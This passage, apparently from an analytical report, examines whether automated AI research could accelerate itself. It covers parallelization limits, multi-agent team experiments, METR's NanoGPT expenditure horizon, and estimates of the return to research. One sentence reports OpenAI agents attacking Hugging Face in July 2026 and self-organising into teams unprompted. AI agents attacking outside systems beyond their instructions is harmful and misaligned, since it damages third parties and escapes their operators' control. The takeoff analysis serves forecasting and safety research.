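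The figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and about 1.2 higher on the LSAT, the law school equivalent. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models each gained about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics competition. Less direct comparisons give higher figures. The Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four standard deviations for each tenfold gain, and the correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests two to six. Redwood Research says its own figure has "huge error bars". Exams have known answers, so progress on them may be a poor guide to progress in research.

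Greenblatt includes more copies in the split because some work benefits from many workers and gains little from greater ability. During very fast progress, a company would also have to train new models quickly, which favours smaller models that are cheaper and faster to run. The split is one plausible choice, and he doesn't claim it is the best.

### Whether any number of ordinary researchers can equal a far abler one

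All of these exchange rates face the objection that a far abler researcher might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could make, in which case converting ability into extra copies makes no sense. For example, a person who had read and understood everything on the internet could connect findings from fields that no human team has ever combined, and might find many important ideas easy to reach. Data on the effect of hiring more ordinary researchers at a company wouldn't predict how much such a person could discover.

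How serious this is depends on the kind of research. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale systems up, see what breaks and fix it. A large number of competent workers is well suited to this kind of work. But AI research could come to depend more on understanding very complicated systems, perhaps because AI systems are better at this than human researchers. A few exceptional researchers would then matter more than a large workforce.

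Tom Davidson, a co-author of the work at Forethought, accepts that no number of average people might equal one genius, and he expects greater ability to drive much of the progress. He therefore converts ability into numbers in small steps, since some number of average researchers can match someone slightly better than average. As an illustration, he supposes that raising ability by one standard deviation is worth tripling the number of researchers. Tripling the number might make progress 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some work and share a limited supply of chips. He then assumes that each further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5.

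After five steps, roughly the distance from the median to the best person in a field of 2 million, progress is 7.6 times as fast, which corresponds to 243 times as many researchers. After eleven steps, the level AI reaches at the end of Greenblatt's split, progress is about 86 times as fast, which corresponds to about 177,000 times as many. Actually hiring 177,000 median researchers for each existing one would not speed up progress that much, because they would run out of separate things to do long before their number got that high.

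Davidson agrees that adding literal copies would eventually stop helping, but he argues that this doesn't invalidate the calculation, because the huge number is only a way to express the effect of eleven steps in ability. His model unrealistically assumes that ability can be converted into copies and that more copies keep helping without limit, and he hopes these two errors roughly cancel out. If each additional standard deviation of ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the model gives the right pace even though the number of copies it implies is absurd.

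This answer works as arithmetic, so the dispute is about whether each step in ability adds as much as the one before. A little evidence suggests that it does within the human range. In the *AI Futures Model* survey of 12 people about research taste, the gain per standard deviation near the top of the profession was almost equal to the gain per standard deviation over the whole range from the median upwards. But 12 opinions are very weak evidence, and they concern only differences that people have seen.

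Above the human range, further steps in ability might become more valuable, because the first system to reach a new level finds ideas that nobody could pursue before, including the easy ones. But Redwood Research warns that returns could fall sharply just above the best humans, even if they show no sign of falling within the human range. Some tasks have a best possible answer, and a good researcher may already be close to it.

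Small differences in the value of each step greatly change the result. If each standard deviation above the best human multiplied the pace of research by 1.5, a system six standard deviations above would multiply it by 11. The total would be 3 if each step multiplied the pace by 1.2, and 34 if each multiplied it by 1.8. Nobody has data that could distinguish these cases, so Davidson's chain is a reasonable method for modest improvements on the best researchers but little more than a guess for systems far beyond them.

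### How much human researchers differ

Human scientists differ widely in how much they produce. According to Lotka's law, a rule of thumb, the number of authors who publish n papers in a field is roughly proportional to 1/n². If the law holds exactly, about 60 per cent of authors publish only one paper, and about one in 16,000 publishes exactly 100. This distribution is much more unequal than a bell curve. But paper counts reflect age, funding and team size as well as ability, and they don't measure how important each paper is.

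Evidence about how much AI researchers differ in ability comes mostly from their own judgement. Redwood Research believes that the best research scientist at a large AI company is much better than the median one at making progress with a given supply of chips. A survey for *AI 2027* asked researchers at AI companies about the value of talent. Their answers implied that a company staffed entirely with researchers as good as its best would progress 2.5 times as fast as the company does now, and 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely with median researchers.

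If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a factor of 6.25 between them equals about 1.8 per standard deviation. The *AI Futures Model*'s figure of 3.7 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile equals about 1.5 per standard deviation. Davidson's illustrative 1.5 therefore fairly reflects what people in the field believe, though it may be slightly low.

Davidson also used the survey to check his own model. In the model, a tenfold gain in effective compute, used entirely to make AI more capable, would make researchers' progress about four times as fast. Combining the survey with Greenblatt's estimate gave only 2.2 times. Under the model's other assumptions, the lower figure makes the better system worth about 14 weaker copies instead of about 100. Davidson concluded that he might have given too much weight to ability.

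Part of the difference arises because Greenblatt's split puts some of each gain into speed and number. Davidson also suspects that the survey understates how valuable ability will be, because it compares the median researcher with the best. Comparing the tenth-best person with the best might better represent a system that is ahead of everyone. Any comparison among people may be a poor guide, since all human researchers have brains of similar size and a few decades to learn, while AI developers can increase training compute a thousandfold.

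### Comparing Claude's research decisions with researchers' own

In one study, Anthropic directly compared the judgement of AI with that of working researchers. Anthropic says it took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher pursued an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

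In a sample of 129 moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Chance alone could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The company chose moments when it knew the researcher had gone wrong, and it says the comparison isn't like-for-like. If researchers choose poorly in one decision out of ten, a model could choose better in most of those cases and still do worse in the other nine out of ten. A score of 50 per cent on this test is therefore below parity with people. The judge, a copy of Claude, could also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

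The comparison is more useful for measuring change between models, because all of them were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at deciding what to try next when an investigation is going badly, which is one part of research taste. But a person had already chosen the problem in every session, and Anthropic still considers people better than Claude at deciding which problems matter.

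## Whether many AI researchers can work usefully in parallel

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains why a company with twice as many AI researchers might progress much less than twice as fast. He contrasts research with factory production. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods because it can do everything twice, but repeating a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if the company can give them different useful work, have them do it at the same time and then combine their results.

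Researchers who avoid repeating each other's work still have to spend time coordinating. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to exchange findings, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Some work also can't start until other work ends, however many people are free to help. For example, nobody can choose the best follow-up to an experiment before the result comes in.

In Jones's equation, the exponent λ accounts for all of these losses, while β accounts for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. With 1,000 times as many researchers, progress becomes about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4 and about 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6. The gap widens as the workforce grows, and with a million times as many researchers the speed-ups are about 250 and 4,000.

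### Trammell's ceiling

When λ is below 1, speeding up progress takes a disproportionate increase in researchers, but enough researchers can still achieve any speed. If λ is 0.4, for example, a company can progress 1,000 times as fast with about 32 million times as many researchers. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and he argues that all the standard models of AI takeoff have this flaw.

His example is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do that in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without one, most of the extra engineers would be waiting to test their changes on the real line.

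Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools and methods that let many researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can put to use. One of his examples of this technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project make good use of more computing power.

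If a company has 1,000 times as many researchers but can use only 100 times as many, progress becomes about 6 times as fast at a λ of 0.4, instead of 16. At a λ of 0.6 it becomes about 16 times as fast, instead of 63. Adding more researchers wouldn't help until the company found better ways to organise them. Until then, it would do better to use the chips for something else, such as running fewer copies at higher speed. A real ceiling would probably be more gradual, with each group of extra researchers adding less than the last.

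The ceiling can also rise. Better robots and simulators might let engineers redesign the factory much faster than they can today. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves compared with how quickly the supply of research effort grows, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. The table illustrates them for a company already at the ceiling, with λ and β both 0.5 and research effort quadrupling each time technology doubles. If usable research effort stayed the same, each doubling would cut the growth rate by 29 per cent because ideas get harder to find.

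| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of technology | Change in the growth rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as fast as research effort | Up 41 per cent | An explosion, as in models without a ceiling |
| Threefold, faster than technology but slower than research effort | Up 22 per cent | A slower explosion |
| Twofold, as fast as technology | None | Steady exponential growth, perhaps at a higher rate than before automation |

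The argument weakens one common kind of evidence for an intelligence explosion. Forecasters often compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms improved more slowly, neither the standard models nor Trammell's predict an explosion from software alone. If algorithms improved faster, the standard models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model it may or may not happen.

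Past data contain little information about how many researchers can work usefully in parallel. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. Human research staffs grow slowly enough for laboratories and journals to adapt, but a workforce of AI copies might grow a hundredfold in a few years.

Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but he argues that its timing depends on how many researchers can work usefully in parallel, which has barely been studied. That seems right, so the argument can't yet count strongly for either side. A ceiling at ten times today's research workforce would matter immediately, while a ceiling at a billion times might not matter for many years.

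### Work that has to happen in sequence

AI research cannot avoid these delays by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they know how earlier attempts turned out.

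Individual experiments also include steps that must happen in order. Training a model involves repeated small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but beyond a certain point, shortening any one experiment requires faster chips or better methods. The same limit applies to the time needed to train each new model.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, extends the argument from experiments to thought. It argues that many agents can share routine engineering, such as adjusting settings and speeding up code, but that new designs and theories depend on insights that come one at a time, so adding agents doesn't produce them sooner. Faster thinking would still help, since a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of insights into less than four days.

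Many AI researchers can probably work usefully in parallel, because finding an insight often takes many failed attempts, and different researchers can make those attempts at the same time. One contributor to a public competition in AI training spent about three days testing some 30 ideas, most of which failed. Thirty copies of that contributor could have tested one idea each and found the successful one much sooner. But they could not have started on an idea that only made sense after that success. A large team therefore shortens the search at each step but does not reduce the number of steps.

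### How AI copies differ from a human team

Human organisations have trouble using many researchers partly because people take years to train and know different things. A new copy of an AI model can start with the same parameters and project record as the existing copies. Copies can also exchange code and experiment logs they can all read at once. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers a project can use when AI takes over the work. He also notes that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found rival companies the way human researchers do.

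Similarity helps copies of an AI system understand one another, but it also makes them likely to make the same mistakes. If one copy overlooks a promising approach, the rest may overlook it too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

Running many copies of an AI researcher helps less if they try the same approaches. Suppose that each approach has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving a problem. If 50 copies each try a different approach, the chance of at least one success is 92 per cent. If they try only five approaches between them, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and if they all try the same one, it is 5 per cent. The extra copies may save time in carrying out each approach, but they don't make up for the approaches that nobody tried.

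Trammell considers the lack of diversity among AI researchers a severe limitation for now. He expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. But more variety would reduce the benefit of using identical copies, because researchers who think differently have to explain more to one another.

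Communication can make the problem worse. Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report, describes an experiment by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard University. Each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The game required 85 per cent of the agents to agree. Research usually requires less agreement, because a laboratory can let two camps pursue different ideas and see which works.

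### Experiments with teams of agents

Controlled experiments confirm that adding agents can greatly improve results or make them worse, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several team designs on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, every team design beat the single agent, by 57 to 81 per cent. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents working independently did 2 per cent better than a single agent, and a team with a central coordinator did 19 per cent worse. The effect of team design was very similar across the three companies' models.

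*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a case closer to many identical copies, because every agent in a team runs on the same model. Performance tends to rise and then fall as the team grows. The text that the agents process grows with the square of their number, so twice as many agents cost about four times as much to run. On logical reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by 27 per cent as the team grew from one agent to eight, because the agents confused one another with repeated information and conflicting arguments.

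A larger team can also complete more work but do it less efficiently. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks when the team grew from 10 agents to 20. But the agents struggled to answer requests and submit finished work in time, and a measure of their efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent for o3-mini. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, and concludes that coordinating 50 or more is largely beyond current models. That experiment ran each configuration only once, so some individual results may be due to chance.

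Better organisation can recover part of the loss. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and proposed small "surgical teams" built around one chief programmer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) adapts this structure to AI agents by restricting which agents communicate with each other, and finds that this can limit coordination overhead as teams grow. In Trammell's terms, this design is a small advance in parallelization technology.

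These academic experiments may underestimate the newest systems, because several used models from 2024 and 2025. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and incoming messages disrupted their reasoning. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hundreds of them formed teams and divided up the work without being instructed to.

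Even so, large teams of recent models show strong diminishing returns. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and that the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which he considers very similar to economists' estimates for human teams.

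The most famous case is much harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a well-known problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in 88 hours. Brown says that OpenAI doesn't know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because it never ran that expensive comparison. He attributes less than 10 per cent of the success to the multi-agent method and most of the rest to the ability of the underlying model.

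Ord's range suggests why a company might use a large team anyway. If λ is 0.6, 10,000 agents work about 250 times as fast as one. A task that takes them 88 hours would then take 1,000 agents about 15 days and a single agent about two and a half years, assuming one agent could solve the problem at all. If it could, the team added only speed, but few companies would have waited until 2029 for a single agent to finish.

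Some evidence suggests that teams of AI agents can improve results as well as save time. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams outscored single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams had the greatest advantage on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Much AI research also involves long tasks with checkable progress, but the paper covers only a few examples.

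### METR's expenditure horizon

Most of these tests use tasks with known answers. METR (2026) instead gave agents a problem that people were still working on. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked at what budget people would start to achieve more than an agent given the same money, and calls this amount the agent's expenditure horizon.

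To estimate what people achieve, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model judge the effort behind past improvements. These rough methods suggest that people need about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, to cut the training time by another 1 per cent. METR then ran six AI models on the problem, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. Each run had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments.

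Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real improvement. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent with a horizon of $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If each 1 per cent of improvement cost people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

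Even if an AI agent beats a person when each has $1,000 to spend, running the agent twice may not double the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, leaving none for a second run of the same agent. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher branches.

The details of the runs fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them rearrangements of a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept, though he described the changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs". At METR's estimated rate, people given ten budgets of $3,300 would achieve an improvement of about 13 per cent, whereas ten separate runs of Opus 4.8 might each find much the same 1.5 per cent improvement. METR didn't test this, because it never varied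 the number of agents working on the problem.

### Naam's case against agent swarms

In his 2026 article *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that many agents can finish work sooner, but argues that adding agents does little to help AI solve harder problems. He thinks AI progress will need conceptual breakthroughs to become self-sustaining. On the present evidence, he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making them.

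Naam's main complaint is that takeoff models assume extra researchers contribute far more than experiments support. In Forethought's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, a λ of 1. Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times, a λ of about 1.4. At that rate, 1,000 times as much labour would make progress nearly 14,000 times as fast. The paper's assumption is hard to reconcile with any of the experiments on teams of agents.

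He also questions whether a constant λ is the right description. With a constant λ, every tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor. He argues that the best evidence on larger teams looks logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase only adds the same amount to the pace, or less. In the table, both patterns start with ten agents working twice as fast as one.

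| Number of agents | Pace if each tenfold increase doubles it | Pace if each tenfold increase adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 million | 64 | 7 |
| 1 billion | 512 | 10 |

Logarithmic returns would stop the software feedback loop from accelerating for long. Each doubling of efficiency would add a fixed amount to the pace of research, but the difficulty of the next doubling would rise by a fixed percentage, so difficulty would eventually grow faster than the pace of research. However, most experiments stop at 100 agents, where the two patterns are still close, and the difference is enormous at a billion. Naam acknowledges that there is less data than he would like and that better methods could change the result.

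His distinction between speed and intelligence is useful, but it is a weaker objection to the takeoff models than it first appears. Those models only require extra researchers to make improvements arrive sooner, not to solve problems that a small team never could. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, small teams eventually matched the scores of large ones, which is consistent with large teams being usefully faster. As Understanding AI points out, a team that speeds up AI research also gives the next team a more capable model sooner. Brown doesn't expect this to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a factor of three.

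Another reply concerns how much insight AI research requires. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is like the kind of mathematics that current systems excel at, where persistence uncovers many fairly easy results. If he is right, large teams would have plenty of separate work to do. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, is unsure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving at a steady and impressive rate.

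### Duplicated effort and harder problems

Records of past research can't easily show whether a large team would waste effort. When a field hires more researchers and gets less progress from each, they may be duplicating work, or the remaining problems may be harder. Both happen over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The distinction matters because better coordination could reduce duplication but wouldn't make the remaining problems easier.

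Experiments that vary the number of agents on a fixed task come closest to isolating the effects of duplication and coordination, because small and large teams face the same problem. But most of the tasks are short and unlike research. METR's study used a real research problem. It found that people spent about the same amount on each 1 per cent improvement while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, but the agents' gains shrank as they spent more. This suggests that the agents ran out of improvements they knew how to find, rather than that the problem became harder for everyone. However, the human costs are uncertain, and the study provides no direct evidence about larger teams.

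Trammell proposes an experiment that would combine the two approaches. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether larger groups became useful. But a larger group gets further in the same period and so reaches harder problems sooner. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same improvement would avoid this difficulty. If 100 agents achieved the first 1 per cent about 16 times as fast as one agent, λ would be 0.6 for teams of up to that size.

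## Whether better AI finds improvements faster than they get harder to find

Experiments with teams of agents help to measure λ, but whether AI research can keep speeding itself up also depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The extra research effort from better AI has to outweigh β.

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's AI research on a fixed supply of chips. The number of copies those chips can run rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, so research effort rises in proportion to A as well. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is research effort to the power λ, divided by A^β. Putting A in place of research effort gives:

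growth rate of A ∝ A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

As A rises, its growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays at the same percentage every year if the two are equal. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

If β is 0.5, a λ of 0.6 makes r 1.2, and each tenfold gain in A raises the growth rate by 26 per cent. A λ of 0.4 makes r 0.8, and each tenfold gain lowers the growth rate by 21 per cent. After a million-fold gain, growth would be four times its original rate in the first case and a quarter of it in the second. The two values of λ differ by only 0.2, the same as the width of Toby Ord's range for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol.

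Forethought's March 2025 paper illustrates the threshold with a simple model. Each AI system writes one research paper a month. Once the systems have written enough papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many systems. The table extends the model by one doubling.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI systems at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes half as many again | Months |
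|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. But when each doubling of efficiency takes only 50% more papers than the last, the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Forethought defines r as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

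Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly. If r is 3 and researchers never duplicate work, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long. AI can still improve a lot when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in slightly under a year before slowing further.

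### Estimating r from past growth

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the same equation describes human work. When A grows at a steady rate, the growth of research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6. If effort also triples, r is 1, and if effort quadruples, r is about 0.8. This method doesn't require separate values for λ and β, which helps because it is hard to tell duplicated work from harder problems in historical records.

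The calculation is reliable only while progress is steady. If effort rises suddenly, the growth of A takes time to catch up, so the ratio comes out lower than the true r. This could make estimates from 2026 data too low, because AI companies greatly increased their use of coding agents that year.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compare growth in several industries with the research effort behind it. The philosopher David Thorstad draws on their study of computer chips in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years only by spending far more on research. Thorstad also cites drug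 research, where the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is about four doublings. On these figures, r for chips is about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Tom Davidson, of about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Despite these high values, chip progress didn't accelerate without limit, because denser chips didn't supply the engineers who designed the next ones.

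For the economy as a whole, r appears to be below 1, since output per person has grown more slowly than research effort. The number of researchers in the American economy has grown to 23 times its 1930 level, but economic growth has not sped up. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, an online essay that reports this figure, argues that diminishing returns are only one possible explanation. If the cause is instead how people fund or organise research, AI research might avoid it.

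Economists agree more about the data than about the explanation. Clancy's later review, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable consensus that, by at least one measure, constant research effort doesn't produce constant progress. But EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a study of more than four decades of data from American firms, which found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to.

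In Jones's equation, the number of ideas per researcher can rise while growth slows, so counting ideas can give a different result from measuring growth. This difference can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because the study of firms also finds that firms turn ideas into growth about as well as before. The evidence for falling research productivity is strongest in particular technologies, such as chips, where researchers can measure progress directly.

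### Estimates for AI software

Forethought gathers estimates of r for several kinds of software. Epoch AI produced all the estimates in the table except the last, which is Forethought's own rough calculation.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90 per cent range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data a system needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
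| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought considers the result for computer vision the most relevant of Epoch's estimates. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch compared this progress with growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its preliminary analysis suggested that r is at least as high for language models. The estimate for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought warns against giving it much weight.

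These figures leave out some kinds of progress. Better fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model, and better scaffolding, the software around it, multiply the gains from better training algorithms. Forethought thinks including them could double r, and counting new abilities that efficiency measures miss could double it again. With these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

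Forethought then reduces the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all this progress happened while computing power was growing. Each increase in computing power may have given researchers new easy ideas that work only at that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they would run out of such ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that supports this concern. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

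In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until a company had the chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the same evidence: researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might instead look for better ways to use small runs, as university laboratories already do.

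Forethought concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is at least decently likely on fixed hardware, though it isn't confident. Its range for r, 0.5 to 2, supports only a weak conclusion because it runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold. The adjustments are also mostly judgement, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

Newer data don't narrow the range much. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. The table below combines that growth with several estimates of how fast algorithms improve.

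| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small pretraining runs) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest pretraining runs) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, an estimate from 2024) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development, an estimate from 2026) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both quantities in their own calculation, which gives an r of exactly 1. They have little evidence for choosing that value over nearby ones, partly because few companies have published the training compute of their models since 2024.

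### Why headcount may be a poor measure of effort

Most of these estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, which could make r too high or too low. If an estimate counts a company's total staff, including salespeople and lawyers, it understates the growth of effort when the research team grows faster than the rest of the company, and the true r is lower. If a field attracts many inexperienced people as it expands, headcount overstates the growth of effort, and the true r is higher.

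Headcount also leaves out computing power, which has become a large part of research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of staff, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by how much a company spends on each. They weight by spending because a company that spends its money well will shift it between inputs until the last dollar spent on each contributes equally. An input that accounts for a third of spending then accounts for a third of the effect of increasing all the inputs by the same percentage.

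Counting computing power as well as staff can change the estimate of r substantially. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number doubles each year, and two-thirds on computing power, which grows 3.3-fold a year. Weighted by spending, research effort then grows about 2.8-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.1, compared with 1.6 if only staff are counted. The weighted figure is better in principle, but no AI company has published the spending data needed to calculate it.

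Coding agents make headcount an even less reliable measure of research effort. If each researcher supervises ten agents, effort can grow quickly while staff numbers stay the same. Leaving the agents out of an estimate would make the return on human research look unusually high.

### The condition when AI does only part of the research

The threshold r > 1 assumes that research effort rises by 1 per cent whenever A does. In practice it could rise by less, because people still do much of the work, or by more, because companies use better algorithms to make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give a more general condition. Progress accelerates if:

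return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Both responses are elasticities, so their product, s, is the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1 per cent.

In Jones's equation, a 1 per cent rise in A directly changes the yearly output of new ideas by 1−β per cent. The extra research effort raises this output by another λ × s per cent. The growth rate increases only if the output rises by more than 1 per cent in total, so λ × s must be greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives r × s > 1.

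An r above 1 is therefore not enough if AI contributes little to research. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency increases research effort by only 0.4 per cent, r has to be above 2.5. If it increases effort by 2 per cent, an r above 0.5 is enough. Forethought's estimate that doubling effective training compute is worth four times as many copies implies the 2 per cent figure, provided that AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. But combining that figure with Forethought's highest estimates of r would count new abilities twice, because those estimates already allow for them.

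The response of capability to efficiency is relatively easy to estimate, because researchers can see how capability rises with training compute across many models. The response of research effort to capability is the hardest part to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a shortcut, which is to multiply γ, the value of ability relative to number, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. While that share is small, even a large improvement in AI adds little to total effort. As companies hand over more work to AI, the share rises and the feedback loop gets stronger, even if r stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the product of the three terms is still below 1.

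### The reproduction number

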